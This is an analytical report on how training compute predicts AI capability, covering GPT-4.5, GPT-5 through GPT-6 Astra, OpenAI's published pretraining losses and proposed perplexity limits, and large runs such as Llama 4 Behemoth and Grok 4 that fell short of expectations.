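In September 2025 Epoch AI wrote that GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which it puts at 246 million H100-hours and $490 million. The middle hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 is consistent with that, at 185 million H100-hours, or about $370 million at $2 an hour. If OpenAI got as much computation out of each chip-hour as xAI did, GPT-4.5 took nearly 4e26 FLOP to train, or 18 times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI presumably based its comparison on its own estimate of OpenAI's cluster, so it doesn't independently confirm these figures.

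The most plausible range is therefore 2e26 to 4e26 FLOP, or about 10 to 20 times GPT-4's training compute. The difference between the two ends of that range is small on a logarithmic scale. By Denain's rule, doubling the compute adds less than four points on GPQA Diamond.

### Scores, price and withdrawal

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at its high setting. Scores are in percent.

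| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 71.4 | 53.6 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.7 | 9.3 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 38.0 | 30.7 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6 | 23.3 | 10.8 |
| MMMLU (academic questions in many languages) | 85.1 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5 | 38.2 | 15.0 |

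GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test in the table. Its gains were largest in mathematics, factual knowledge and science, and smaller in programming. On SimpleQA it also gave wrong answers less often, 37% of the time compared with 62% for GPT-4o. In OpenAI's own comparisons of the two models, testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers 57% to 63% of the time, depending on the kind of query.

The smaller o3-mini scored far higher than GPT-4.5 on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, where reasoning training helps most, and far lower on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts. GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run seems to have added mainly knowledge, which a chain of thought can't supply.

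GPT-4.5 was expensive to serve. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. TechTalks' *Was GPT-4.5 a failure?* puts those prices at 15 to 30 times those of GPT-4o and 3 to 5 times those of o1. On launch day OpenAI said it might not keep the model in its API, the service through which developers use its models, and about six weeks later it announced that it would withdraw the model from the API. The withdrawal shows that the model wasn't worth its running cost to OpenAI, but a model can be too expensive to serve and still be as capable as its training compute predicts.

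### Evidence that it fell short

One critic called GPT-4.5 "a nothing burger", according to Fortune, and disappointed users shared its weaker benchmark results. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, ran a poll in which people generally preferred GPT-4o's answers. That result contradicts OpenAI's preference tests, but Karpathy said his sample might be far too small. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and regarded that as a disaster.

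While these reactions compare GPT-4.5 with its rivals, Mertens and colleagues assess it relative to its own compute. Its residual, or model effect, is 1.3 log-odds below that of Llama 2 70B, equivalent to a 50-fold difference in compute. Mertens and colleagues interpret GPT-4.5's residual as a sign that it used compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models.

That result depends on the 4e27 FLOP they assign to GPT-4.5, which is at least ten times any plausible figure. The table shows the model effect at lower compute figures, holding their other estimates fixed (including the 0.79 gain in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute). It also shows the capability GPT-4.5 would have had on Ho and colleagues' scale if OpenAI had used GPT-4's methods and only added compute. Its observed capability is 2.09.

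| GPT-4.5's compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Capability from compute alone | Model effect relative to Llama 2 70B (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4e25 | 3 | 1.79 | +0.1 |
| 2e26 | 10 | 1.98 | −0.3 |
| 4e26 | 19 | 2.10 | −0.6 |
| 4e27 | 190 | 2.48 | −1.3 |

If GPT-4.5 was trained with 2e26 FLOP, its model effect is equivalent to using compute 2.5 times less efficiently than expected. At 4e26, the factor is about 5. Similarly, Epoch AI's imputation found that GPT-4.5 scored like a typical model trained with 6.4e25 FLOP, which is about a third of 2e26 and a sixth of 4e26. Imputed figures can easily be wrong by a factor of three, so the shortfall may not be real at 2e26, and at 4e26 it is just outside the 90% interval. Either way, the shortfall is small compared with the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found among models from major developers.

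GPT-4.5's score in the capability column is lower than expected. Using 10 to 20 times GPT-4's compute would by itself account for nearly all of GPT-4.5's gain, and almost two years of progress in methods should have raised the score further. With the usual 0.3 units a year from better methods, a model trained with 2e26 FLOP should have reached about 2.6, roughly 0.5 higher than GPT-4.5 did.

Much of that gap probably comes from the lack of reasoning training. The yearly gain of 0.3 is based on the models that set capability records, which by early 2025 were reasoning models. If reasoning training is worth ten times the compute, or 0.39 units, subtracting all of it lowers the expected value to about 2.2, which is 0.1 above the observed value. This is the largest reasonable correction, since part of the trend comes from models released before o1. GPT-4.5 therefore fell between 0.1 and 0.5 units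 short, but the yearly gain could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and that uncertainty could explain most of the shortfall.

If GPT-4.5 really did fall short, a shortage of text is one possible cause. OpenAI's staff said that data had, in some respects, started to limit them more than compute with GPT-4.5. Two months before the release, Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, had told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would "unquestionably end" because there is only one internet. But by the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, a run of 2e26 FLOP wastes only about a tenth of its compute with half the ideal number of tokens, and about 40% with a quarter. A shortage would have to be severe to explain even a twofold loss, unless OpenAI also had to use worse text.

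### From GPT-4's score to GPT-4.5's

The prediction is easiest to follow on GPQA Diamond, because Epoch AI both tested the older models and fitted the curve. In its tests, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33%, with a standard error of about 3 points, compared with 25% for guessing.

1. Ten times the compute adds about 12 points by Denain's rule, which takes the expected score to 45%.
2. Methods that improve 3- to 6-fold a year are worth 9 to 36 times the compute after two years. By the same rule, that adds another 11 to 19 points, for an expected score of 56% to 64%.
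3. OpenAI reports 71.4% for GPT-4.5. Its figure for GPT-4o is about 5 points higher than Epoch AI's, so the comparable score for GPT-4.5 is nearer 67%.

GPT-4.5 therefore beat the prediction by 3 to 11 points without any reasoning adjustment. It also beat the prediction when measured from GPT-4o, a more recent starting point. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4o's compute at between 1e25 and 5e25 FLOP, so a run of 2e26 would be 4 to 20 times larger and should have added 7 to 16 points. The gain over GPT-4o in OpenAI's table is 18 points.

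GPQA is only one benchmark, and it is among GPT-4.5's better ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the gain over GPT-4o was smaller, at 7 points. Some of the GPQA gain may also have come from post-training. OpenAI says it used new techniques to train GPT-4.5 on data derived from smaller models. If those included reasoning models, GPT-4.5 learned a little from them by distillation.

A wider comparison also puts GPT-4.5 near the line. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, fitted benchmark scores to pretraining compute for eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of 2024. Methods had little time to improve in that period, so compute should explain most of the differences in score. Extended to ten times GPT-4's compute, the fitted lines predict scores that GPT-4.5 matches or beats. The lines are probably too steep, which makes the test harder, but Meta's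 models weren't especially efficient, which makes it easier. The result shows that GPT-4.5 kept up with Meta's 2024 methods, though OpenAI presumably hoped to be ahead of them.

### Which expectation failed

The relation between compute and capability held for GPT-4.5, though the model may have fallen short of what its compute predicted by an amount that is common among individual models. GPT-4.5 gives little support to the claim that pretraining had stopped working. In the figures listed in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, its loss was close to that of the much later GPT-5.5.

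The clearest mistake was to compare GPT-4.5 with the models people were already using, when the prediction for a tenfold increase in compute starts from the GPT-4 of 2023. In Epoch AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) scored 43%, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 49%, and o1-preview (September 2024) scored 70%. Users who had followed these releases had already seen about half of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in GPT-4o, and all of it in o1-preview. Epoch AI gives the same explanation for the later disappointment with GPT-5, which was also a large advance on GPT-4 but came after many smaller releases.

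The assumption that each new GPT would feel like an equally large step was also wrong. OpenAI's numbering made GPT-4.5 half a step, and the scaling relation gave no reason to expect another gain as large as GPT-4's. If OpenAI planned to call the model GPT-5, its staff made a similar mistake. To justify that name, better methods had to add as much as the extra compute did, and the benchmark evidence suggests that, outside reasoning, they added less.

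Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, expected pretraining to hit diminishing returns in 2025, according to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, but he insisted it wasn't dead. Both can be true, because each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. That was acceptable while developers had no way to improve a model with less compute, but by February 2025 they had one. Reasoning training had put o1 27 points ahead of GPT-4o on GPQA for little extra compute, while GPT-4.5 gained 18 points with at least four times GPT-4o's compute. The obvious next step would have been to apply reasoning training to a model of GPT-4.5's size, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken OpenAI too long or used too much compute for experiments.

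## GPT-5 to GPT-6.2: testing compute against published pretraining losses

OpenAI put its reasoning training into a smaller model instead. GPT-5, released in August 2025, beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including programming and search, but very likely took less compute to train. If it used about a fifth as much as Grok 4, as Epoch AI estimates, it took around 1e26 FLOP, a quarter to a half of the likely figure for GPT-4.5.

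A year later OpenAI returned to larger runs, and in November 2026 it published pretraining losses for its models going back to GPT-3.5. Until then, nobody outside the company had been able to follow its base models over time. The losses help show when OpenAI's progress came from pretraining rather than from other sources.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that OpenAI had focused on post-training, where the returns were best. Post-training had used about a hundredth as much compute as pretraining, so tripling it took far less additional compute. With the new reasoning methods, it also helped at least as much as tripling pretraining.

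That doesn't explain why OpenAI stopped well short of GPT-4.5's total. Epoch AI thinks the company couldn't yet use that much compute well in post-training. Scaling up reinforcement learning takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and good training tasks, which take time to design. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at programming and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI is less sure that the lower cost of serving a small model mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one.

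Chips were also in short supply. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and by one estimate, 44% of its compute went to inference.

GPT-5 still scored close to its compute-based expectation on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. GPT-4 scored 1.60. Five times the compute adds 0.27, and 2.4 years of better methods at 0.3 a year add 0.72, giving an expected score of 2.59. GPT-5 scored 2.65. The match is partly circular, because Ho and colleagues estimated the yearly gain from the best models of the same period, some of which were reasoning models.

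Starting from GPT-4.5 gives a much worse forecast. With a quarter to a half of GPT-4.5's compute and six more months of progress, GPT-5 should have scored between 2.0 and 2.1. If reasoning training is worth ten times the compute, or 0.39 units, it explains most of the gap between that forecast and GPT-5's actual score.

Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, Epoch AI thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

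### The forecast for GPT-6

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. OpenAI also had large new data centres on the way. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It acknowledged that a shortage of good text or reinforcement learning tasks could prove this wrong.

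The forecast was almost certainly right. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's largest training run so far, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

OpenAI hasn't published a FLOP figure, but the hardware supports the claim. Each of Astra's 100,000 or more GPUs is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in the same number format. At equal utilisation, 100,000 of them would match the middle estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute (63,000 H100s for 122 days) in 31 days, and the highest estimate (100,000 H100s for 165 days) in 66 days. Infobae put the length of Astra's run at 90 to 120 days, without citing a source.

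Given that duration, training Astra took roughly 1.6e27 to 2.1e27 FLOP, about 100 times GPT-4's compute. Under the old naming convention, a model trained with that much compute would have been called GPT-5.

Astra's capability was slightly below what a forecaster would have expected from a training run of its size. GPT-5 has an ECI of 150 by definition. Using 18 times the compute should add about 12.6 points, and 13 months of better methods should add 8.7, for an expected score of about 171. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166. The five-point shortfall is within the error, since better methods could add anywhere from 3 to 13 points a year.

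### What OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published "Perplexity and Intelligence", a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It gives the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on a test set that the company uses to track pretraining. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that the test data come from OpenAI's internal codebase.

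Pachocki's text gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent unnamed model. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a probability of about 40% (as a geometric average), and the recent model gave it about 47%. The other results appear only on a chart. The table uses the blog thezvi's reading of that chart and a comparison by Microsoft. The ECI scores come from Epoch AI, except GPT-4.5's, which is converted from its score of 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale.

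| Model | Released | Log-perplexity | Basis of the loss | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 0.99 | OpenAI's text | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | OpenAI's text | 125.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | close to GPT-5.5's | Chart, read by thezvi | about 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4's | Chart, read by thezvi | 153.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | mid-2026 | about 0.82 | Microsoft's comparison | 162 |
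| Unnamed model | – | 0.76 | OpenAI's text | – |

As thezvi interprets it, the loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2, a later model in Astra's series. OpenAI's next internal model has an even lower loss.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

In the 33 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the ECI rose by 28 points while the pretraining loss hardly changed. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. This fits SemiAnalysis's claim that OpenAI built the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, whose training compute was probably about the same as GPT-4's. A forecaster who followed only OpenAI's pretraining compute would have missed most of the gain.

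OpenAI released only one much larger base model in those years, GPT-4.5. The extra compute lowered its loss to about that of GPT-5.5, which came out at least a year later. The flat loss therefore doesn't show that larger pretraining runs had stopped working.

It is harder to explain why better methods didn't lower the loss. If algorithmic efficiency had improved threefold a year, a model trained 33 months after GPT-4 with the same compute would have had about 20 times the effective compute. By Kaplan and colleagues' power law, its loss should have been about 0.78.

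OpenAI may have used some of the improvement to make its models cheaper to run. A small, overtrained model can use better methods and just as much training compute as a larger one and still only match its loss.

The measurement may also understate progress. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. The new vocabulary is about twice as large, so an average token may cover more text and be harder to predict. Suppose each token covered 10% more code. A model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would then score 1.00 instead of 0.91, and a model that still scored 0.91 would have improved as much as if it had been trained with seven times the compute. The real increase for OpenAI's code could be much smaller. The tokeniser change came too early to have caused the fall in 2026.

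### The fall in 2026

From GPT-5.2 to Astra, the ECI rose by 12 points in nine months, or about 16 a year, compared with about 10 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. This time the pretraining loss improved too, which suggests that better base models contributed to the gain. The loss can't show how much they contributed, because OpenAI was also improving its post-training over the same months.

The extra compute alone could explain the lower loss. By the same power law, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times GPT-4's compute, or 7e26 FLOP. Astra probably used more than that, although the unnamed model at 0.76 may not be Astra.

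But OpenAI credits research as well as compute. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in the two, without saying how much each contributed. He attributes a smaller part to automation, and says AI systems have contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also credits years of research and large bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

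Astra may differ from its predecessors in network design as well as in the size of its training run. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls the model "lightly looped". A looped model passes each token through some of its layers more than once, so it does more arithmetic per parameter and the usual 6ND formula underestimates its compute.

Microsoft's MAI-2 Base gives some idea of how much methods can affect pretraining loss. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for it, in the same range as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft used OpenAI's test set, with permission, and the same tokeniser, so the two figures are directly comparable.

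Microsoft also disclosed the hardware. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), pretraining took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. With 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, that gives:

16,000 × 5e15 per second × 3.3e6 seconds × 0.4 = 1.1e26 FLOP

The estimate of 1.1e26 FLOP is probably too high. MAI-2 Base is a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion active parameters, so by 6ND, Microsoft would have had to train it on more than 200 trillion tokens to use that much compute. Llama 3.1 405B used under 16 trillion. Even 50 trillion tokens would bring the total to only 2.4e25 FLOP, close to GPT-4's. The chips may have run far below 40% utilisation, which can easily happen when a model has 2.8 trillion total parameters and uses so few of them for each token.

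MAI-2 Base therefore used at most about half the compute of GPT-4.5, and possibly less than a tenth. If GPT-5.6 Sol's base is at least as good as GPT-5.5's, MAI-2 Base also matched GPT-4.5's loss. That would be at least a twofold gain in efficiency over about two years, and possibly more than tenfold. Microsoft isn't a fully independent case, because it has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032 and may have learned from OpenAI's methods.

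Microsoft claims a large efficiency advantage over other developers too. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports the company's claim that its pretraining was 4 to 12 times as efficient as that of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, measured in FLOP. If differences that large are common, we can't tell from a fall in one company's loss how much compute it added. To separate the effects of compute and efficiency, we would need either the compute behind each of OpenAI's losses or the losses of two models trained by the same method with different amounts of compute, and OpenAI has published neither.

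### How much the loss figures can show

All of these results are for code from one company. Hindustan Times describes the test data as a fixed, held-out snapshot, so the test didn't get easier for newer models. But a developer could lower the loss by training on more code, without making the model better at anything else. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. He chose code because OpenAI relies on these numbers most to judge its own progress.

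A lower loss on code doesn't guarantee a lead in programming. By Lee's figures, Astra has the highest score of any model on the mathematics version of the ECI, at 170, but it scores 164 on the software engineering version, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. thezvi, who reports this, doubts it but thinks it possible, and says OpenAI admits that it held out little data. Newer training data could produce such a curve on a fixed test. Recent text covers the programming libraries and habits that OpenAI's staff used when they wrote the held-out code, so a model trained on it may predict that code better than an older model of equal ability. That could exaggerate the fall in loss in 2026, but it wouldn't easily explain the low loss of GPT-4.5, which is older than GPT-5.2.

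Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains from chain of thought, as became clear in the years up to GPT-5.2. Separately, Google DeepMind researchers caution that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS.

Nobody knows the floor for this code, meaning the lowest loss a perfect model could reach. Kaplan and colleagues' power law has no floor. If the floor were 0.5 and the loss above it fell with an exponent of 0.154, as in one published fit, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take 19 times the compute. With a floor of 0.6, it would take about 70 times the compute. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as the loss approaches its floor, but he expects each small improvement to bring a larger gain in intelligence.

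### Loss or compute as a shared yardstick

Pachocki published the losses to support his proposal that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring would be one example of such progress. He hasn't proposed a first limit or a date, but he expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

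The main argument for using loss instead of compute is that loss reflects improvements in methods. Under a compute limit, a developer could keep improving its models by using the same FLOP more efficiently. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, made this argument in a personal capacity and said loss was "directionally much better than just compute", though perhaps not exactly the right measure. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, called perplexity a natural metric to track and limit. MAI-2 Base supports their case, because judging it by compute would have made it look much weaker than GPT-4.5.

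But loss can be a very poor indicator in cases where total training compute would at least have changed. A limit set a little below GPT-4's loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 but probably allowed GPT-5.2, which reasoning training had made far more capable. Outsiders can also roughly check compute by counting chips, but they have to trust the developer for the loss. A company could keep its loss above the limit by training on less of whatever the test contains.

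Comparisons across companies need a common test set and a correction for tokenisers. Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte instead of loss per token:

bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

If a token covers four bytes of code on average, MAI-2 Base's loss of 0.819 nats per token is about 0.30 bits per byte. Models with different tokenisers can be compared in bits per byte, so another model could be scored on the same test, as long as its developer hadn't trained on the test data.

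Developers can predict loss before a training run from smaller models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so loss shares one of compute's advantages for forecasting. Predicting what a model will be able to do at a given loss is much harder. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, but Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results began only with the model at 0.76. He also says it wasn't at all clear in advance which capabilities would appear at which loss.

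It is plausible that an ability appears suddenly once pretraining loss falls to a particular level, since *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found such thresholds for some tasks. thezvi objects that everything about OpenAI's models was improving at the same time, so the lower loss may not have caused the jump in mathematics. One model is too little evidence to decide, especially when the comparison doesn't control for post-training.

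More companies would have to publish their pretraining losses before anyone could test the relation properly. thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to do so, arguing that even if the figures can't be compared across companies, they would show how fast each company's pretraining is improving. Anthropic may have to wait until 14 December, when the legally restricted "quiet period" around its recent share listing ends.

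## Large training runs that fell short of expectations

A large training run falls short if its model does worse than other models of about the same date and compute. The date matters because methods improve, so a model can beat everything from two years earlier and still fall short. The comparison should use benchmarks that the developer didn't select, since developers tend to announce a model with the tests it does well on.

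Any judgment that a training run fell short has to allow for normal variation between models and for error in the compute figure, which may be off by a factor of 3 even when the developer has published the details. If the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found is symmetrical, one major-developer model in ten needs at least six times as much compute as a typical one to reach the same score. A model that seems to have wasted half its compute is therefore not unusual.

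### Megatron-Turing NLG 530B

Microsoft and Nvidia built Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, report that they trained it on 270 billion tokens:

6 × 530e9 × 270e9 = 8.6e23 FLOP

That is 2.7 times GPT-3's compute and 1.7 times Gopher's. The scores below are in percent, with no worked examples in the prompt.

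| Test | GPT-3 | Gopher | Megatron-Turing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 74.5 | 76.6 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 70.2 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 78.9 | 79.2 | 80.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.0 | 81.8 | 82.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a text) | 60.5 | – | 78.2 |

Smith and colleagues claimed new records on several tests, and their model did lead. But it beat Gopher by only 1.5 points on average across the four tests reported for both models. Its 18-point lead over GPT-3 on BoolQ comes mostly from the format of the questions. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3's score rises to 76.7% and the gap shrinks to 6 points.

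Chinchilla, which DeepMind described two months later, is the closest match in date and compute. It used about two-thirds as much compute and scored slightly higher on HellaSwag, at 80.8%.

The way Microsoft and Nvidia split their compute between parameters and training tokens explains most of this. Megatron-Turing had about 0.5 training tokens per parameter, half of Gopher's already very low ratio. By the corrected version of Hoffmann's loss formula, a compute-optimal run could have reached the same loss with 2.9e23 FLOP, so the split wasted about two-thirds of the compute. Gopher's split wasted about half. Correcting for both shrinks Megatron-Turing's compute advantage over Gopher from 1.7-fold to 1.2-fold, and a forecaster should expect a gain of about a point or two from an advantage that size.

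### Gemini 1.0 Ultra

Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4, and the two models performed at roughly the same level. Epoch AI estimates Gemini's training compute at 5.0e25 FLOP, 2.4 times its estimate for GPT-4.

On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, 2.4 times the compute should add about 0.15 units, and nine months of better methods should add another 0.22. Together, these gains equal about 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a model that only matched the earlier one seems to have fallen clearly short.

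The compute figures are too uncertain to support that conclusion. GPT-4's compute could have been as high as 4.4e25 FLOP, and methods may have been improving at the slow end of the estimated range. If both are true, the expected lead would be only 2 or 3 points. Epoch AI also estimated Gemini's compute partly from benchmark scores, which tends to hide a shortfall.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced two models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one called Behemoth, which was still in training. Behemoth is a mixture-of-experts model with nearly 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion are active for each token. The training data came to more than 30 trillion tokens:

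6 × 288e9 × 30e12 = 5.2e25 FLOP

Meta trained it on 32,000 GPUs, each performing 3.9e14 operations per second. At that speed, the run would take about seven weeks.

According to VentureBeat, Meta announced Behemoth with scores of 95.0% on MATH-500, 73.7% on GPQA Diamond and 82.2% on MMLU-Pro. Meta said the model beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks.

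These scores are good for the amount of compute Behemoth used. OpenAI reported 71.4% on GPQA for GPT-4.5, which probably took four to eight times as much compute as Behemoth. DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.1% three months earlier with about a sixteenth of Behemoth's compute. By Denain's rule, 16 times the compute adds about 14 points, so a forecaster starting from DeepSeek-V3 would have predicted 73.5%, almost exactly the score Meta announced.

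Meta then held the model back. It had never publicly committed to a date, but in May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the release had slipped to "fall or later", according to Fortune (2025). According to Reuters' *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (2025), engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and staff questioned whether it improved enough on earlier versions to justify a release. Meta didn't comment.

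Part of the disappointment should have been predictable. Behemoth has nearly five times the total parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, but its training used only about 1.4 times as much compute. By Denain's rule, the extra compute adds less than 2 points on GPQA, so almost all the improvement had to come from better methods and data. Grok-3, released earlier in 2025, used nine times as much compute as Behemoth.

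The published scores are also less trustworthy than those of a released model, because Meta chose the benchmarks and outsiders couldn't repeat the tests. For example, VentureBeat says Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on MMLU-Pro, but Mertens and colleagues list GPT-4.5 at 84.6%, which is higher than Behemoth's score.

Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. *Llama 4 is a technical triumph and a strategic stumble* describes how researchers then noticed Meta's disclosure that the ranked version was an experimental one "optimized for conversationality". Meta had released a different version to the public.

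### Grok-3 and Grok 4

xAI's Grok-3 (4.6e26 FLOP) and Grok 4 (about 5e26) were the largest known training runs of their time. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, it led on two of the hardest public tests. One was ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC Prize's visual puzzles, and the other was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many academic fields.

Grok 4's lead on those tests didn't extend to a general lead. Transformer reports that it wasn't judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 is the better comparison because Epoch AI's compute figure for Claude Opus 4 is based partly on benchmark scores. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the compute, a gap larger than the usual error in a compute figure and close to the sixfold gap that marks the least efficient tenth of models.

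But GPT-5 was one of the best models of its day, so the field's general trend is a fairer standard. Starting from GPT-4's capability of 1.60, 24 times the compute adds 0.53 units and 2.3 years of better methods add about 0.70, for an expected score of 2.83. If Grok 4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which scored 2.65, it fell short by roughly 5 ECI points. The yearly gain from better methods is so uncertain, however, that the expected score could be anywhere from 2.4 to 3.3, so Grok 4 may have done no worse than its compute predicted, even though it compared badly with GPT-5.

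xAI's apparently equal split between pretraining and reinforcement learning makes the comparison harder still. The fitted relation comes mostly from models that spent nearly everything on pretraining, so it may not suit Grok 4.

### Where Meta and xAI stood in 2026

Both companies kept building data centres faster than they improved their models. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) projected that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, though much of it would go to recommendations and advertising. Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio links 27 data centres on six campuses. But Muse Spark, Meta's first model after Llama 4, trailed two open Chinese models on most benchmarks when it came out in April 2026.

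At about that time, Second Thoughts wrote in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) that there was "no obvious reason" to believe Meta would ever produce a cutting-edge general-purpose model. But in October Meta released Muse Wonder Full, trained at Prometheus. The model scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. A month later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

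xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026, has had more computing capacity than it needed for its own models. Second Thoughts describes how it handed its first large data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic, and Kan and colleagues put its sales of GPU capacity to Anthropic and Google at $26 billion a year.

SpaceXAI's models have stayed fairly close to the leaders. In August, Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one AI index, according to iClarified's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index* (2026). In November, Musk said the unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which was then seven weeks old. He predicted that Grok 5 would surpass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) notes that he gave no benchmark results to support this.

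### Why large runs disappoint

SemiAnalysis analysts Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) give the most detailed explanation of any of these cases in *Meta Superintelligence*. They blame Behemoth's failure on its architecture, its data and poor preparation.

Patel and colleagues think one of Behemoth's architectural mistakes was how it handled long texts. To save memory, Meta divided the text into fixed blocks, and in most layers a token could draw only on earlier tokens in its own block. This does little harm in a short answer, but a long chain of thought crosses many blocks, and the model can lose track of its earlier steps. They think Meta didn't notice the problem in time because it lacked good tests for long texts.

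The other was the routing of tokens to experts. Most mixture-of-experts models send each token to the experts that suit it best. Meta began with the reverse, in which each expert takes the tokens that suit it best. This gives every expert an equal share of the tokens during training, but it works badly when the model generates an answer one token at a time. Meta switched to the usual method partway through the run, and the model ended up clearly worse than one that had used it from the start.

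Meta also switched from public collections of web text to its own crawler during the run, and had trouble cleaning the new text and removing duplicates. Weak data could explain much of the shortfall, since filtering makes a large difference in controlled experiments. But nobody outside Meta can separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture, because both changed in the same run.

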